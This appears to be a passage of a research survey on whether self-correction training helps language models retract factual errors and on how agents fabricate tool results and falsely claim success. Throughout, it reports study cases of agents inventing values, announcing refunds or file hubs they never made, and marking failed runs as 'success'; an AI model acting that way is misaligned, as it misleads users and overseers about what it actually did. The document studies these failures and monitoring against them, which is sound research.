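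Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, ran Qwen3 models on TriviaQA with and without a reasoning phase to see what thinking does to answers that would otherwise have been right. In the 8-billion-parameter model, thinking changed the answer from wrong to right on 11.74% of all questions and from right to wrong on 7.50%. It therefore corrected about 25% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 14% of the right ones. For the 32-billion-parameter model, those rates were 26% and 10%.

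In one case, a model with thinking off correctly answered that Australia administers Christmas Island. With thinking on, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Wang and colleagues found that when the direct answer was right but the thinking answer was wrong, the thinking trace often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". They describe these phrases only in the traces that went wrong, so it's hard to say whether the hesitation caused the errors or just accompanied them. The thinking model also wasn't given the direct answer, and both answers were randomly sampled, so some of the changes are due to chance rather than revision.

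Reflection may also pull a claim towards the wording of the prompt, which in the Clinton example already contains "born in New York City". *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) assumes this effect in its account of reflection but does not demonstrate it.

The strongest evidence for entrenchment concerns training. Suppose a model reasons that Mount Everest is in Arizona, takes this back, and then correctly names Everest as the world's highest mountain. Rewarding the final answer makes the whole response more likely, including the sentence about Arizona. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) tested whether models then remember such claims.

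Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models by reinforcement learning on 3,609 factual questions, once from TriviaQA and once about a collection of articles and short books. GPT-4.1-mini identified false statements in responses that had reached the right answer. Atmakuru and Goyal turned each statement into a multiple-choice question that included it as an option, then tested versions of the model saved before and after the relevant training step. After the step, models were 4.83 percentage points more likely to choose the false statement. For false statements about questions left out of training, the change was 0.17 points.

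Retracting a claim made almost no difference. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, the increase was 3.61 points for statements the model had retracted in its reasoning and 3.67 for those it had not, and the other five models showed the same pattern. When the correct option was "None of the above", models chose it 7.23 points less often after training. The memories also lasted through a second pass over the training data.

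Choosing an option in a test isn't the same as telling a user something false, but the models also became more likely to write the false statements. Atmakuru and Goyal contrast this with mathematics, where backtracking is useful, though they didn't run the same test there. The contrast is plausible because an abandoned step in algebra usually concerns the numbers of one problem, so remembering it does little harm, while a false claim about Everest can come up again in any later conversation. If developers use the same training method for facts as for mathematics, backtracking may correct an error in the current answer but make the model more likely to repeat it later.

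### Practising correction on factual questions

Training can also target factual answers directly. In *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models*, Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina (2025) had a model answer questions and revise its answers, then fine-tuned it on the successful revisions, repeating this for up to ten rounds. They used this method, called STaSC, to train two small models on 500 items from Natural Questions, a collection of simple factual questions, and tested them on 500 others.

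In one version, the first answers always came from the untrained model. Phi3-mini got 29.4% of these right, and its revised answers reached 37.4% in the best round. Qwen2.5 1.5B got 21.2% right at first, and its revisions peaked at the same figure. In another version, the first answers came from the newly trained model each time. Training only on revisions raised the accuracy of Phi3-mini's first answers to 39.2% and of its revisions to 39.4%, so by the end revising added almost nothing.

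The eight-point gain for Phi3-mini is one of the few cases in which imitating a model's own corrections worked. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, since Moskvoretskii and colleagues report the round that scored best on the test questions. They also count an answer as right if it contains the expected text anywhere, which favours a revision that mentions more candidate answers. They don't report separately how often revision fixed wrong answers and how often it spoiled right ones.

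Wang and colleagues tried to keep reasoning from leading a model to a wrong answer when it would have answered correctly without it. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores a reasoned answer against other reasoned answers to the same question. Their method, MARGO, compares six reasoned answers and two direct ones for each question, so a wrong reasoned answer gets a low score if the direct answers are right.

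The models were trained on TriviaQA and tested on six sets of factual questions. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy with thinking rose from 27.6% to 29.6%, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions brought it to 27.9%. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of questions on which thinking turned a right answer into a wrong one fell on TriviaQA and on two question sets not used in training. These results show modest transfer from one set of factual questions to another. However, all the tests consist of short questions with short answers, and training worked only when it used questions on which thinking made a clear difference. When trained on randomly chosen questions, the 4-billion-parameter model barely improved.

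*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on direct answers, with no written reasoning, also improved recall. None of these training studies examined whether the model tells the user that an earlier answer was wrong.

### Answers a model could recognise as wrong

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied that last step in three ordinary models. They asked for people of a given profession born in a given city, as in the Clinton example, and for a child of a given parent. They kept a wrong answer only if the model contradicted it when asked separate follow-up questions, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" Each error was therefore the model's own, and the model had the knowledge to catch it, unlike the factual errors in *Self-Correction Bench*. Small models fixed at most about a tenth of those, even when they appeared in a user's message.

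Yang and Jia then put the answer back into the model's turn and let the model continue. The test sets also contained correct answers. In the table, recall is the share of wrong answers that the model retracted, and precision is the share of retracted answers that were wrong.

| Model | Birthplace questions, recall | Precision | Parent questions, recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 90.1% | 14.8% | 77.2% |
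| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2% | 88.2% | 2.9% | 96.7% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 13.2% | 98.8% | 1.5% | 88.2% |

The models rarely retracted an answer, but when they did, they were usually right to. Stopping before any check could begin seems to explain only some of the missed retractions. Llama ended its reply straight after the name in 74% of the birthplace cases, and when Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the name so that Llama had to continue, the share of its wrong answers that it retracted rose to 57%. The same change had no effect on Llama's retractions on the parent questions. Qwen retracted only 11% of its wrong birthplace answers, even though it almost never stopped after the name.

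Yang and Jia trained a probe on the models' activations just after an answer to find out what else was missing. The training answers came from three unrelated sets of factual questions, and half of them were right. They call the probe's output the model's belief that its answer is correct. This belief is the model's internal assessment at that moment, and it may differ from what the model would say if asked directly.

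The probe was poor at telling the models' right answers from their wrong ones, but much better at predicting which answers they would retract. A model's uncertainty about its answer predicted retraction much less well than the probe did. In the Clinton example, a model may have stored the fact that she was born in Chicago, but just after it writes her name, its activations resemble those that follow a true answer, and it doesn't retract.

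### Changing the belief

Belief and retraction could be correlated because of a common cause, so Yang and Jia intervened on the models' activations. They took the average difference between activations after right and wrong answers in the unrelated question sets, and added or subtracted it at the last token of the model's answer. Pushing towards disbelief raised the retraction rate above 70% for every model on both kinds of question, while pushing towards belief brought it close to zero.

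The push made retraction more frequent but no more accurate. Llama retracted 93% of its wrong birthplace answers, but the precision of its retractions fell to 52%. The test had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so Llama also retracted about 87% of the right ones.

Disbelief seems to keep the model writing after the name, often to add a detail such as the person's actual birthplace. Steering cut Llama's rate of stopping after the name from 74% to 0.2%. Disbelief also seems to change the information that later words draw from the name. When Yang and Jia copied only this information from a steered Llama into an unsteered one, recall on the birthplace questions rose from 26% to 54%. Copying only the model's attention to the name raised it only to 27%.

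Yang and Jia also tested the same direction on 188 GSM8K maths problems that Llama had answered wrongly. GPT-4.1 marked the first wrong token in each solution, and they steered at that token and the nine before it, over a wider range of layers. Steering towards disbelief led to the right answer in 37.8% of cases, and steering towards belief did so in 17.6%. Yang and Jia put the benefit at about 20%, which matches the difference between the two. This is a fairer figure than 37.8%, because steering towards belief also corrected some solutions, presumably just by disturbing them.

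In one of these problems, a computer restarts partway through a download and the download has to begin again. Llama normally wrote that 60% of the file remained. The steered model wrote the same thing, then noted that the download had to start over and counted the whole file. A direction found in trivia answers could therefore trigger a correction in arithmetic. But GPT-4.1 had already located each mistake, and the test included no correct solutions, so it didn't measure whether steering would make the model change correct work to incorrect.

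### Teaching a model when to disbelieve itself

To make retraction accurate, Yang and Jia fine-tuned the models on the models' own answers, adding "is the correct answer" after right ones and "is not the correct answer" after wrong ones. On new questions of the same kind, Llama's recall rose from 0.26 to 0.85 for birthplaces and from 0.15 to 0.90 for parents. Precision fell from 0.90 to 0.78 on the birthplace questions and rose from 0.77 to 0.90 on the parent questions.

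After this training, wrong answers produced lower belief scores than before. The original steering directions could still raise the fine-tuned model's recall on the birthplace questions to 100% or lower it to 28%. Yang and Jia conclude that fine-tuning made the model's belief more accurate while keeping the mechanism that turns disbelief into retraction.

Retracting more wrong answers did not make the model more accurate. When the fine-tuned Llama answered such questions from scratch, it retracted 71% of its wrong birthplace answers, up from 27%, but its accuracy stayed at 8.4%. On the parent questions, it retracted 82% of its wrong answers, up from 9%, and its accuracy fell from 31.6% to 22.6%. Many of these retractions would still help a user, since a warning is useful when most answers are wrong.

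All of these results come from testing the model on the kind of question it had trained on. An appendix in one version of the paper reports a transfer test, in which Llama trained on one kind of question and was tested on the other. The appendix also includes results for a Llama model trained on the unrelated question sets used to build the probe. The table shows the share of wrong and right answers that Llama retracted, calculated from the published precision and recall by taking half of the answers in each test set to be wrong.

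| Trained on | Birthplace: wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted | Parent: wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26% | 3% | 15% | 4% |
| The same kind of question | 85% | 24% | 90% | 10% |
| The other kind of question | 67% | 62% | 34% | 17% |
| Unrelated factual questions | 52% | 26% | 30% | 18% |

After training on parent questions, Llama retracted 67% of its wrong answers to birthplace questions but also 62% of its right ones, so recall alone overstates the transfer. It had learned to retract answers but had barely learned which ones to retract. The untrained model retracted far fewer answers but separated right from wrong better. When Llama was trained on birthplace questions and tested on parent questions, or trained on the unrelated questions, it did tell right from wrong to some extent, though nowhere near as well as on the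 questions it had practised. Yang and Jia suggest that a larger and more varied training set might help.

The model may already contain the information it needs to retract answers accurately. Yang and Jia trained a second probe on Llama's own right and wrong birthplace answers, and it was 82% accurate on new ones. When they used the probe's predictions to decide which way to steer each answer, Llama reached a recall of 0.74 and a precision of 0.81, close to the fine-tuned model's scores, without any change to its weights. This test also used only birthplace questions, and such probes often fail on data unlike their training data.

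Across these experiments, the tendency to retract disbelieved answers transfers well. A direction derived from general trivia questions controlled retraction in three models and on two other kinds of question, still worked after fine-tuning, and had some effect in mathematics. There is no comparable evidence that the ability to recognise which answers are wrong transfers. A model trained on questions about birthplaces may learn to retract the wrong answer "Hillary Clinton", but that gives little reason to expect it to reject a wrong treaty date or keep a correct one.

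## How false claims about tools and actions arise

A model can check a sum by calculating it again, and it can sometimes check a birthplace by recalling the fact another way. To check the statement "I have cancelled your booking", however, it has to look at the log of the calls it made and the results it received, because whether the statement is true depends on what happened in the booking system.

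False claims about tools and actions come from agents, which are language models that act through tools such as databases, web searches and file systems. An agent fabricates tool use when it reports a result from a tool call that it never made or that did not return that result, such as giving a temperature without querying the weather service. It makes a false action claim when it says it did or completed something it did not, such as announcing a refund without issuing one.

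### Invented values, actions, states and outcomes

In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) tested nine models on 224 office tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Google Calendar and the project-management service Linear. They scored each task by comparing the service's database before and after the run, so an agent's account of its work could not affect its score. Their list of errors distinguishes several kinds of fabrication.

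| What the agent invents | How it appears |
|---|---|
| A value | The agent uses an ID, name or date that appears in neither the request nor the log |
| An action | It says it did something that does not appear in the log |
| A state | It says that something exists or has changed when it has not, such as a file it never created |
| An outcome | It says the task is complete despite evidence that it is not |

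An agent makes a false action claim when it tells the user about an action, state or outcome it invented. It fabricates tool use when it presents an invented value as a tool's output.

Pysklo and colleagues distinguish these false claims from reasoning errors. An agent makes a reasoning error if it forgets a file it created, but it invents a state if it reports a file it never created. Guessing a setting without checking is also a reasoning error, but presenting the guess as a known fact is an invention.

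The paper used Gemini 3 Flash to label 3,955 runs. The model found inventions in 36.8% of them, with rates ranging from 12.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 61.7% for Llama 4 Scout. The overall rate leaves out invented values, which the paper groups with other parameter errors, and includes claims that agents made only while working, so it doesn't measure how often agents misled users. Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the nine models it judged.

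In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5, working as an agent, saw evidence that it had failed and still reported success. It had to create a hub, a shared collection of files in Box, and add some evaluation results to it, without documentation for the service. It found the eight files but tried to add them to a different kind of collection, and the service returned empty fields. It then listed the existing collections, found only "Favorites", and noted that this was not the one it needed. It did not fix the problem, and its final message said that it had created the hub, added the eight files and verified the result.

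With the right documentation, the same model created the hub, added the files and listed the hub's contents to confirm. Across all nine models, documentation reduced the share of runs with inventions by 21.2 percentage points. Many inventions therefore seem to occur when an agent doesn't know how to do what the user asked.

### An answer written before the tool has run

Suppose a user asks an agent for the temperature in Mumbai. Normally, the model writes a call to the weather tool and stops. The software around the model, often called the harness, runs the call and adds the result to the conversation. The model then uses it to answer.

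But the model may keep writing after the call and add a final answer of 31 °C in the same output. If the harness looks for a final answer first, it ends the session without running the call, and the user receives a temperature that no tool returned. The figure is plausible for Mumbai, and a model that reconsiders it will probably arrive at something similar. The log shows that the figure didn't come from the tool, because it contains no weather result.

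Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, studied 13 models with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools and found that most of the fabrication came from models writing a tool call and a final answer in the same output. Among the nine proprietary models, this happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which no tool ran.

The share of runs with fabricated tool use ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini fabricated results in 8.0% of its runs. These estimates are low because the fixed rule used to count cases missed about a third of those that a language model flagged. By the language model's count, Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate was 65.5%. Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

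Gurram attributes the rates to the combination of model and harness. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of its runs with this harness and in 93.5% with its native format for tool calls, so the harness created more opportunities to fabricate a result. The models also differed in how often they fabricated one when no tool ran. By the language model's count, GPT-4.1-mini did so in 28 of 30 such runs and GPT-4o-mini in 29 of 120.

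The simulated tools do not seem to be the cause of the fabrication. On a separate set of 80 tasks, four OpenAI models fabricated results in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and in 11.6% when they repeated the tasks with real ones. A developer could probably prevent most of the fabrication in the main experiment without any correction training, by making the model stop after each tool call.

Fabricated results can also earn high scores. On the same 306 runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% when a program looked for words from a reference text, but only 5.6% when Gurram checked the calls and their results. The reference texts described the tasks without giving the correct values, so an answer could pass by mentioning the right city. If developers used the word-matching score as a training reward, they would reinforce fabrication.

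### Failures that look like results

A tool can also run but return nothing useful. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied what a model tells the user in that case. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash call tools for fictional banks, warehouses, hospitals and other organisations and made every call return an unusable result. Some results reported an error, while others had the status "ok" but lacked a valid value.

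The table shows how often the model answered dishonestly when prompted to base its answer on the tool's result. In almost all of these cases, it gave a value that the result did not support. In a few, it declined to answer but gave a false reason.

| Result of the call | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| Server error or timeout, reported as an error | 0% |
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |
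| Garbled value | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Missing field | 14.0% |
| No data | 8.1% |
| Text cut off before the value | 3.5% |

When the tool reported an error, the model passed that on to the user. When the status was "ok", it gave a dishonest answer in about 19% of cases on average. The study counts an answer as fabricated if it repeats unusable text as the value, such as an account balance of "#Zx!!". A user would notice that, but not an invented balance of $4,182.30. Some of the answers behind the 45.3% rate for redacted values may be harmless in this way.

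Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, used harder tasks that had several steps, involved real files and databases, and usually allowed another way to reach the answer. They introduced nine kinds of fault into 2,100 runs by four agents and compared the final answers with the correct ones. The table shows five of the faults.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
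|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data, with no error | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000. The correct total was $48,750. The agent's arithmetic was right, and its answer agreed with everything in its log.

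Partial data caused the most fabrication here, but in Sethi and colleagues' experiment, text cut off before the value caused the least. This is probably because their cut-off text visibly lacked an answer, while a model can still calculate a total from half a sales table. Fabrication seems to depend on whether the result contains something that could pass for the answer.

Kaynar and colleagues tested this by keeping the task and the point of failure fixed and changing only what the tool returned. In the pooled results, misleading partial data led to fabrication in 35.2% of runs, and an explicit denial led to it in 16.0%. For DeepSeek-V4, the figures were 25% and 0%. An error message does not guarantee honesty, because in tasks with several steps an agent can carry on after a denial and fill the gap itself.

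DeepSeek-V4 was the best of the four agents, with 67.6% of its answers correct and 5.5% fabricated overall, but it fabricated 27.2% of its answers when the data was partial. Claude Haiku 4.5 was nearly as accurate overall, at 62.9%, but fabricated 19.0%. An agent's ability to recover from a fault is therefore distinct from its tendency to admit failure.

### Do retries and reasoning prevent fabrication?

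When a fault was permanent, agents that retried the same visibly failing call three or more times reported failure in 82.2% of runs and fabricated an answer in 7.0%. Agents that retried at most once fabricated an answer in 20.7% of runs. This counts against the idea that repeated failure causes agents to invent answers.

Retrying is mostly a sign that the agent has detected a problem, so the link between more retries and less fabrication doesn't show that retrying makes agents honest. Runs with partial data had the highest fabrication rate, and they had few retries because nothing visibly failed. When a tool denied access outright, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. Retrying also rarely helped with permanent faults, where only 10.9% of runs with three or more retries ended in a correct answer.

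Agents did little to recheck data that arrived without an error message. In 554 of the 609 runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication.

Gurram found a similar lack of suspicion by changing one argument in an agent's first tool call after the agent had written it, for example from London to Manchester. The tool returned a normal result for the wrong city. Of 516 tasks that agents completed correctly without the change, they got 286 wrong when the argument was changed. In 152 of these, the agent had originally written the right argument and never repeated the call correctly. Rechecking its own choice of argument would have found nothing wrong, so the agent had to compare the result with the request to notice the error.

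Written reasoning seems to reduce fabrication somewhat. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from reasoning before each action, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers barely changed. With partial data, fabrication rose from 38% to 52%. Telling the agents never to invent values reduced fabrication overall but not with partial data, presumably because they didn't know anything was missing.

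### Wrong assumptions in coding agents

Programming gives agents many chances to make false assumptions about their surroundings, but the computer exposes many of these mistakes. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) looked for hallucinated tool calls in 4,398 runs of SWE-agent, a system that fixes reported problems in software projects. A hallucinated tool call relies on something that isn't there, such as a missing file or a function that the program doesn't contain.

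At least one such call appeared in 43.9% of runs, including 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. Much of this gap may reflect length, because failed runs averaged about 30 actions and successful ones about 16. The rates are closer as a share of all calls, at 8.2% in failed runs and 6.2% in successful ones.

These calls are mostly mistaken guesses, not false reports to a user. An agent that tries to open a missing file usually gets an error message, so it doesn't have to check for the mistake unprompted. Correction can still be slow or fail. Shan and colleagues followed 1,606 episodes in which they could identify the missing item. In the episodes that ended in recovery, agents needed a median of three steps to make a valid call. In 30.3% of all episodes, agents never retried after the error.

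An agent may also start a task without the tool it needs. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) took tasks that several agents had completed, removed the tools that every successful run had used, and asked nine models to judge whether each task was still possible. A checked sample suggests that about 94% of the altered tasks were impossible. Averaged over four collections of tasks, GPT-5.5 wrongly decided to go ahead in 23.5% of cases, and Qwen3.5-9B had the highest rate, at 73.9%.

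Going ahead isn't itself a false claim, but the agent must then eventually admit failure or invent a result. GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B were the least likely to go ahead when they should have stopped. They also completed the fewest of the original tasks, so some of their advantage may come from stopping more readily in general.

### Claims that the task is done

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents claim success after failing. The main data came from tau2-bench, a test in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests and a program checks the final database state. In one example, an airline agent said it had updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database had no record of either.

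Agents failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs. Advani classified 35.6% of the failures as false success, 43.5% as honest failure and the rest as ambiguous. False success thus occurred in about 6% of all runs. Its share of each model's failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

The classification relied on phrases in the closing message, such as "successfully" or "I cannot", and agreed with human labels in 91.5% of 200 cases. But a run counts as failed whenever the final database is wrong, so an agent that moved a passenger to the wrong flight and accurately said so could also count as a false success, although it didn't invent the action. The rate of false action claims may therefore be lower than these figures.

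On AppWorld, a second test in which agents operate email, shopping and payment apps, the agents recorded "success" or "fail" themselves, so the count didn't depend on wording. Of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded result, agents had marked 75.8% as "success". This figure covers only two agent designs with older models such as GPT-4o, and excludes runs that stopped without recording a result.

Qwen3-Max-Thinking is a reasoning model, but in these runs it tended to reason about why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Kaynar and colleagues found that reasoning had a protective effect when they compared the same agents with and without it. Advani's result doesn't contradict this, because Advani compared different models and Qwen's high rate could have other causes. Together, the findings suggest that reasoning helps when the model uses it to examine the tool's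 result.

False success made up 45% of failures on airline tasks and 48% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks. The rate may be lower in telecom because the simulated customer could check whether a change had taken effect. However, telecom was the only domain with this kind of check, and it differed from the others in many ways.

### What a correcting model would have to check

The best way to check an agent's claim depends on the claim. If the agent reports a temperature, the log should contain a weather result with that number. If it says it issued a refund, the log should contain a refund call and a response confirming it. It is even better for the agent to look up the account afterwards, as Claude did when it listed the contents of the hub.

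Rereading an agent's final message is a poor way to check whether it succeeded. Advani asked five language models to distinguish false success from real success on tau2-bench, using various prompts. The best score was 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and it came from a prompt that left out the final message. The models tended to believe confident wording whether or not the agent had succeeded. A simple classifier trained on word patterns scored about 0.83 on new tasks.

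Access to the log was also not enough to identify false successes reliably. In AppWorld, a typical false success contained only calls that read data and changed nothing. When Advani told GPT-4o that such calls could not complete a task that required a change, its score for separating false success from honest failure rose from 0.39 to 0.54, still close to guessing.

Sethi and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash to state whether the tool's retrieval had succeeded before answering, and listed what counted as failure. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Adding an instruction to verify the result, without giving the model the option of reporting failure, reduced them only to 6.5%. The model could evidently recognise most unusable results but often didn't act on this unless asked. However, every result in the test was unusable, so a model that always reported failure would have scored perfectly.

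Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that compared the values in an agent's answer with the tool results and recalculated totals in code. A second language model also checked for errors during the run. Together, these checks cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%.

The monitor helped less with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. An answer based on half a sales table matches the log, and recalculating the total from those rows gives the same wrong number. To catch this error, the agent has to question the result and check it against separate evidence, such as a count of the rows in the original table. Repeating the query would not have been enough in this experiment, because the fault persisted and the tool returned incomplete data again.

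## Whether correction training reduces fabricated tool use and false action claims

No published study appears to have tested this directly by training a model to correct its mathematics or code, having it work as an agent without further training, and counting how often it takes back false statements about what it did. The closest studies either train models on mathematics and check whether they invent tools, or train agents to recover from failed tool calls and check whether they finish their tasks.

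### The direct test

Suppose an agent has told a user that it cancelled a booking, but the log in its context shows that the booking system rejected the call. The user thanks the agent and asks about the weather. If self-correction learned on mathematics transfers to this case, the agent should become more likely to mention that the booking still stands.

The test needs three versions of one model: the original, one trained to correct its mistakes in mathematics, and one trained on the same problems but rewarded only for its first answers. It would run all three on the same prepared conversations, then on conversations in which they had made the false claims themselves. Some claims should be true, to show whether a model has only learned to apologise.

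Recovery, detection and retraction need separate scores. Recovering from an announced error takes little initiative, because the tool has already reported the problem. Noticing a silent error requires the agent to question a result that looks normal. Retraction is a further step, because an agent that said it had cancelled a booking may later find the booking still active and cancel it properly without mentioning that its earlier message was false.

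Existing ways of labelling agents' reports would need some changes. For example, if an agent claimed success and then retracted the claim in the same message, Advani's phrase matching would label the message ambiguous because it contains phrases of both success and failure.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) is a better starting point. The researchers asked twelve recent models to review collections of files, recorded which files' contents reached the model, and had another model compare the final report with that record. Agents missed at least one file completely in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of those runs they explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% they didn't mention the gap. Adding a follow-up message from the user, with the log still in the agent's context, would test whether agents retract their false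 claims.

### Reasoning training and invented tools

The closest evidence against transfer comes from *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote two requests for each of 296 tools, and a model could answer neither without that tool. For one request the model had no tools, and for the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response was to admit that it lacked the necessary tool. A language model judged whether the response invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

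Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, which involves no tools. As the model got better at math, it hallucinated tools more often on both kinds of request. They show this rise in a graph without exact figures, so its size is uncertain.

They give figures for the same model after reinforcement learning on tool tasks. One version reasoned before each call and the other called tools directly. They also tried two remedies on the reasoning version.

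| Version | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, irrelevant tool | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| With reasoning, plus a prompt forbidding tools not provided | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| With reasoning, plus training to prefer honest admissions | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

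Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase in hallucination is associated more with the reasoning step than with reinforcement learning in general. The two training runs used the same data and reward, which supports this conclusion. But the reasoning version also learned far more from its training, as its reward shows, so it may have hallucinated more because training had changed it more. Comparing the versions at equal reward would help test this explanation.

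The model got much worse at recognising when it didn't have a tool, even though its score on a separate test of tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5. A general decline in following instructions doesn't fully explain this, since its score on a standard instruction-following test only fell from 62.4 to 59.8.

Other comparisons give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 hallucinated tools more often than instruction-tuned models of the same size, but the distilled models were not trained from those instruction-tuned models. Switching reasoning on in Qwen3-8B avoids that problem because the weights stay the same. Its hallucination rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8% when the model was offered an irrelevant tool, but only from 4.1% to 5.4% when it was offered no tool, a difference of about four requests.

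Yin and colleagues tried to explain the effect of mathematical training by comparing the model's internal representations before and after training on GSM8K. On a similarity score where 1 means identical, mathematics problems stayed above 0.9 in every layer, but tool requests fell below 0.75 in early and middle layers. The researchers suggest that training disrupted the model's handling of tools as a side effect. However, the comparison doesn't show whether representations of tool requests changed more than those of other non-mathematical requests, or whether the change caused the hallucinations.

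These models learned to solve problems rather than to correct answers, and the test scored their first response. A model trained in correction might invent just as many tools but then retract more of its claims. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that practice in mathematics makes a model more careful in general.

The effect may also be weaker in newer models. In *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks models' statements against a simulated world, GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was 4.8% both with reasoning disabled and with a high reasoning budget. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% with the maximum budget. The test involves no missing tools and compares amounts of reasoning, not training methods, so it can't refute Yin and colleagues' result.

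### Recovering from announced errors

Training can teach agents to recover when a tool returns an error. In *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on their own failed tool calls. After each failure, they added an error message to the conversation, had the model make several new attempts, and rewarded the better ones.

They tested the models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which includes tasks requiring tool calls over several turns. The 8-billion-parameter model's success rate rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points among tasks in which it made at least one error, and its rate of success without any error rose by 1.75 points. Overall accuracy reached 46.75%, compared with 42.75% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

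The gains extended to tools that were not in the training data. The recovery-trained model completed 51.3% of the retail tasks in TAU-Bench, a customer-service test, compared with 39.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning. But a variant of ordinary reinforcement learning reached 47.0%, and it outperformed recovery training on the retail tasks in the newer TAU2-Bench, 39.5% to 36.8%. These scores count completed tasks, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from recovery.

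During this training, a second model that could see the correct call wrote an error message for each failed call, so the model being trained never had to find an error unaided. It received a message even when its call was well formed and only the arguments were wrong, though a real tool might have returned a normal result for some of those calls. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the specific messages with one generic message, accuracy on BFCL fell to 44.00%. Much of the benefit therefore depended on being told what was wrong.

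In *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) trained models to diagnose a failed tool call in writing before trying again. They created the failures by changing the order of calls, repeating a call, choosing the wrong tool or corrupting the arguments. On a test with the same four kinds of failure, training raised Llama 3.1 8B's repair rate from 0.7% to 4.7% on the first attempt and from 6.8% to 26.4% within five attempts. The model's accuracy rose only from 5.1% to 7.1% on an earlier version of BFCL, which Su and colleagues did not construct.

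Learning to persist may also make agents less likely to report a failure. In *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a model trained with undisturbed tools failed 808 tests that involved a temporary tool error. In 380 of them it made no second call, and it often told the user that the tool seemed to have failed and to try again later. A model trained with a range of disturbances failed 702 tests. It made no second call in about 240 of them but made a wrong call in about 462, up from 428. Trying again was the right response because the errors were temporary, but if the tool had stayed down, it would have been honest to tell the user that the tool seemed to have failed.

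### Silent errors

A silent error can look exactly like success. In one run from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success response, and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. Its log also showed a success, so it needed to look at the order itself to find the error.

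Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, trained Qwen3-4B on retail customer-service tasks with nine kinds of tool failure. Six came with an error message, and the other three were silent errors, in which the tool returned partial, outdated or false data. During training, the model also had notes on which recovery strategies tend to work after each error.

On new retail tasks with failures, the model completed 20.1% without the notes before training and 26.4% after. Giving the untrained model the notes helped more, raising its completion rate to 36.9%. The trained model completed 40.8% with the notes.

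Training helped about as much with silent errors as with announced ones. When both models had the notes, training added 4.5 to 10.5 points for silent errors and 1.0 to 12.5 for announced ones. This is encouraging, but an agent can complete a task without noticing a false value if the value doesn't affect the outcome. Transfer beyond retail was small. Without the notes, training added 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on BFCL, and made no measurable difference on telecom tasks.

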